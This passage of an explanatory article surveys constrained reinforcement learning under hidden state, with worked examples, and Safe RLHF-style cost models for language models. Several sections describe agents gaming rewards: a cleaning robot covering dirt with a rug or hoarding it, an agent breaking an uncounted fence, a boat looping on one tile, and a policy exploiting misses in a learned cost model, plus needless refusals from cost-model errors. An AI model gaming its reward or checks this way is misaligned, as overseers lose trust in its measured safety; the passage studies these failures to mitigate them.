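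Under their assumptions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode with a chosen high probability. They also report better safety and reward than competing methods on simulated benchmarks, and tests on real hardware. But the agent must see the state, and the model must predict the effects of untried actions from those of similar actions. In the crossing, the agent learns nothing from detouring or looking about what happens when it goes into a blocked passage, so a learner that assumed the worst about GO would detour forever.

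### The last few observations as the state

Most of the theory of constrained reinforcement learning assumes a visible state. When the state is hidden, a learner without a model can't compute its belief, and it can't store a separate estimate for every possible history. Zaccaria and colleagues keep only the last l actions and l + 1 observations of each history and treat this window as the state of an ordinary constrained MDP.

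The window works if older events hardly affect the current belief. Zaccaria and colleagues state this as a condition called filter stability. When the same action and observation follow two histories that led to different beliefs, the distance between the beliefs must shrink to at most 1 − κ times its previous value, for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, each step at least halves the distance, so less than a millionth of it remains after 20 steps.

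The condition tends to hold when the state changes at random and each observation reveals little, but it can fail when a hidden fact is permanent. Suppose the agent in the crossing can look repeatedly, and two histories have led to probabilities of 0.012 and 0.1 that the passage is blocked. After one "blocked" reading, these become 0.1 and 0.5, so the difference grows from 0.088 to 0.4. An agent with a short window would also forget a "blocked" reading after a few steps, even though the passage was still blocked.

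If the condition holds, the expected discounted cost of a policy in the window model differs from its true cost by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

when the cost per step is between 0 and 1. The same bound applies to the reward. For κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and l = 20, the numerator is about 0.0000019 and the denominator is 0.01, so the error is at most about 0.0002.

The designer should subtract this error from the limit, because a policy that exactly meets a limit of 0.692 in the window model could have a true cost of 0.6922. If the learner uses a limit of 0.6918 instead, every policy that meets it in the window model has a true cost of at most 0.692. The stricter limit may lower the reward, and some policy must meet it with room to spare. To ensure this, Zaccaria and colleagues require that some policy have a true cost more than 2δ(l) below the original limit.

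A window of 20 steps is far too long for a table. With four actions and five observations, there are 5²¹ × 4²⁰ possible windows, about 5 × 10²⁶. A four-step window reduces this to a manageable 800,000, but for κ = 0.5 the error bound is then 12.5, which is more than the highest possible cost of 10. A window needs at least nine steps for a limit of 0.692 to stay above zero after the error bound is subtracted, and there are about 2.6 trillion windows of that length.

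### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. To update the policy for a window g, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × penalized value) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With η = 0.05, if one action's penalized value is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by about 5%.

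Zaccaria and colleagues bound two averages over the K policies that training produces. The average optimality gap is the best reward within the limit minus the average reward of these policies. The average violation is how far their average cost exceeds the limit. Both bounds contain the window error, the error in the estimated values and a term proportional to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of iterations halves only the last term. More data can't remove the window error. For a fixed window, halving the part of the error that data can remove takes at least 16 times as many observations. Zaccaria and colleagues know of no earlier bounds of this kind that cover reward and cost together for a learner in a constrained POMDP.

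Some policies can exceed the limit even when the average violation is zero. With a limit of 0.692, half of the policies could have a cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 1.384, and the final policy could be in the second half. Zaccaria and colleagues say they don't guarantee that any individual policy, including the last, meets the limit. An operator could draw one of the K policies at random before each run, and the expected cost would then equal the average. As with the mixture of two plans in the crossing, some runs would use a policy known to exceed the limit.

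They tested the algorithm on a grid of 49 cells. The agent starts at the left edge and tries to reach a goal on the right. It doesn't see its position, only one of five labels such as "safe", "near hazard" or "goal", and in 10% of steps the label is random. Each step in an unsafe cell has a cost of 1, and the expected discounted cost may not exceed 0.692. After 10,000 iterations, the averages were as follows:

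| Window length l | Reward with the constraint | Cost above the limit | Cost above the limit, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 | 1.158 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 | 1.504 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 | 0.922 |

Longer windows improved both reward and cost, as expected from the theory. But even with a four-step window, the average cost was 0.929, about a third above the limit. A planner with the full model and exact beliefs did better on both, with a reward of 3.426 and a cost of 0.684. The averages include policies from early in training, when the multiplier was still low. Zaccaria and colleagues also didn't tighten the limit in these runs, because they didn't know κ. When they tightened it in a separate experiment with l = 3, cost and reward both fell.

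These runs also don't show how well the algorithm learns from experience, since it received exact values for each policy in the window model. In another experiment it estimated those values from 64 runs per iteration, and the results were generally worse.

### Learned summaries of the past

A neural network can compress the history instead of cutting it off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) does this for simulated robots that see only camera images. Its method, Safe SLAC, summarizes the history in a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and updates it after every action and image. The network is trained to predict the next image, the reward and whether a cost will occur. A network trained only to predict images could ignore a hazard that covers a few pixels, because the hazard has little effect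 on prediction accuracy. Training it to predict cost as well makes this less likely.

One network uses the latent state to estimate future reward, and another, the safety critic, uses it to estimate future cost. The policy update combines the two estimates with a multiplier. Hogewind and colleagues found that a policy based on the latent state did better than one based on a truncated history. They report results on standard benchmarks that are competitive with those of more complex methods. They state their limit for undiscounted cost, but the safety critic learns discounted cost, so a late violation affects the policy less than the limit implies.

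Some later work trains the policy on imaginary runs generated by the learned model. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) does this to reduce the number of real runs the agent needs, using a model built on a recurrent network that carries its summary from step to step. Zaccaria and colleagues also cite PIGDreamer (2025), which trains such a model using privileged information.

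None of these learned summaries has a bound like δ(l). An error in the latent state is also hard to notice, because the safety critic uses that same state. As with ConstrainedZero's summary of the belief, two situations with the same summary get the same estimate, even if only one is dangerous.

### Does a separate cost prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means that an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Wendl and colleagues say that separating reward from safety prevents agents from exploiting the reward function through harmful behaviour. This is right for the harms that the cost covers. A reward set too high by mistake can outweigh a fixed penalty, as in the crossing example when the reward for a clear passage rose to 20, but under a constraint it can't make failures beyond the bound acceptable.

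The constraint does not limit harms outside the failure set, and it can make them more likely. Suppose the agent can also break through a fence beside the passage, which earns 8.5, and the designer forgot to count this as a failure. Without a constraint, the agent goes through the passage at once, earning 9, and does not break the fence. With a bound of 0.01, the best permitted plan through the passage earns 7.82, so the agent breaks the fence in every run, and its measured failure probability is zero. A penalty for failures in the passage would have the same effect.

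*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between flawed rewards and environments that leave constraints implicit, although the two overlap. A cost limit helps with implicit constraints once someone has written them down. But many hacks are harmless and just useless, so a safety cost wouldn't include them. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent is supposed to sail around a track and earns a reward of 3 each time it enters a golden tile. It earns more by stepping back and forth on one tile than an expert does by completing the laps. To prevent this, the designer would need to write a constraint against this particular trick or learn one from the expert's runs.

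Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests a cost on known ways to game the reward. A cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells is meant to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can also earn reward by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and never delivering it. Trained on the sensor reward alone, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 for each covered piece and for any dirt the robot still held at the end. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two pieces. Both policies had a final sensor score of 23.

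In this world, the sensor's total gain always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of tricks. If the designer caps the tricks at K, the robot must therefore make at least the gain minus K deliveries. The equation holds only because the constraint counts every trick possible on this grid. If the robot could also block the sensor's view, the gain could rise without a delivery or a counted trick.

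Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the paper's totals show a remaining cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the run with a piece of dirt it had picked up but not delivered, which is one of the two tricks. Discounting may have contributed. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps after the pickup is worth less than the sensor's reward of 1 for the pickup itself. The experiment uses a fixed penalty weight, one layout and 20 demonstrations of cleaning without either trick. It therefore provides evidence that a well-chosen cost signal helps, but little evidence about how constraints compare with penalties.

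A list of tricks that is complete for one agent may be incomplete for a stronger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) varied the size of agents and the amount of training they received on nine flawed rewards. In some cases, a larger model switched to a qualitatively different policy, and the true reward dropped sharply. A designer who built the failure set by testing the smaller model would have left that policy out.

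In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) note that experts often can't put their own safety rules into words. Their agent instead learns from safe demonstrations and estimates how likely a state is to be among those the experts visited. They warn that some methods of this kind can favour steps that are little more than 50% likely to be safe if the reward is high enough. A separate constraint should prevent this trade between reward and danger, but the trade can still occur here because the safety signal is only an estimate.

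Optimization amplifies the effect of errors in a learned cost model. Suppose that 1,000 harmful actions earn more than any safe one, and the cost model recognizes 99% of them as harmful. A random harmful action has only a 1% chance of being missed. But an agent that searches for the highest reward at an acceptable estimated cost will find one of the ten that the model misses and repeat it. It then does harm in every run while its estimated cost stays within the limit.

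### Language models with a cost model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Comparing answers is difficult when people have to weigh usefulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first marked whether each answer was free of risk in 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

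The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which should score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. Dai and colleagues wanted to maximize reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead limited the average cost plus a safety margin d, and adjusted a multiplier during training.

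The average cost is less informative here than in the crossing, because negative costs can offset positive ones. If 90% of answers score −1 and 10% score +8, the average is −0.1, so with d = 0 the model meets the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. A larger d makes harmful answers less likely, but it isn't a bound on their probability.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and collected new prompts between rounds by trying to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the result significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. Both improvements matter because a model can avoid harm by refusing to answer, much as the agent in the crossing can always detour. They also report that the adjusted multiplier balanced the two aims better than a fixed weighting.

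Later methods change the constraint, the training procedure or the cost model:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the trained model is safe. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it writes.
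- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects to the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs for its three trained models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also does without a fitted reward model, and proves convergence for conversations with no fixed length.
- *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses violations during training. It requires every policy that the learner runs to meet the harmlessness constraints, including the slightly altered ones that it tries only to collect feedback.

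*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the original cost model for rating safe answers as unsafe. In two examples, that model gave safe answers scores of 0.80 and 0.70, while the paper's own cost model gave them 0.05 and 0.35. The paper attributes the errors to training on rankings, which forces the model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. Ranking alone need not cause an error, because both scores can stay below zero, and the safety labels push them there. Two examples are also too few to estimate an error rate. Errors of this kind lead to needless refusals, but they don't show that a language model has learned to exploit its cost model.

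An evaluation can detect exploitation only if its judge was not used in training. HC-RLHF's plots of helpfulness against harm use scores from its own trained reward and cost models. If the policy learned to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, these plots would not reveal the harm. The human evaluations by Dai and colleagues could catch such answers if the test prompts elicited them and the evaluators recognized the harm.

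These methods also rarely model a hidden state. They treat the prompt, or the conversation so far, as the full state. But a worried parent and somebody planning a murder could ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in the same words. A cost model given only the text can at best learn the average harm over everyone who might ask. A constrained POMDP would include the user's intention in the hidden state and maintain a belief about it, so the planner could compare asking a clarifying question with answering immediately or refusing.
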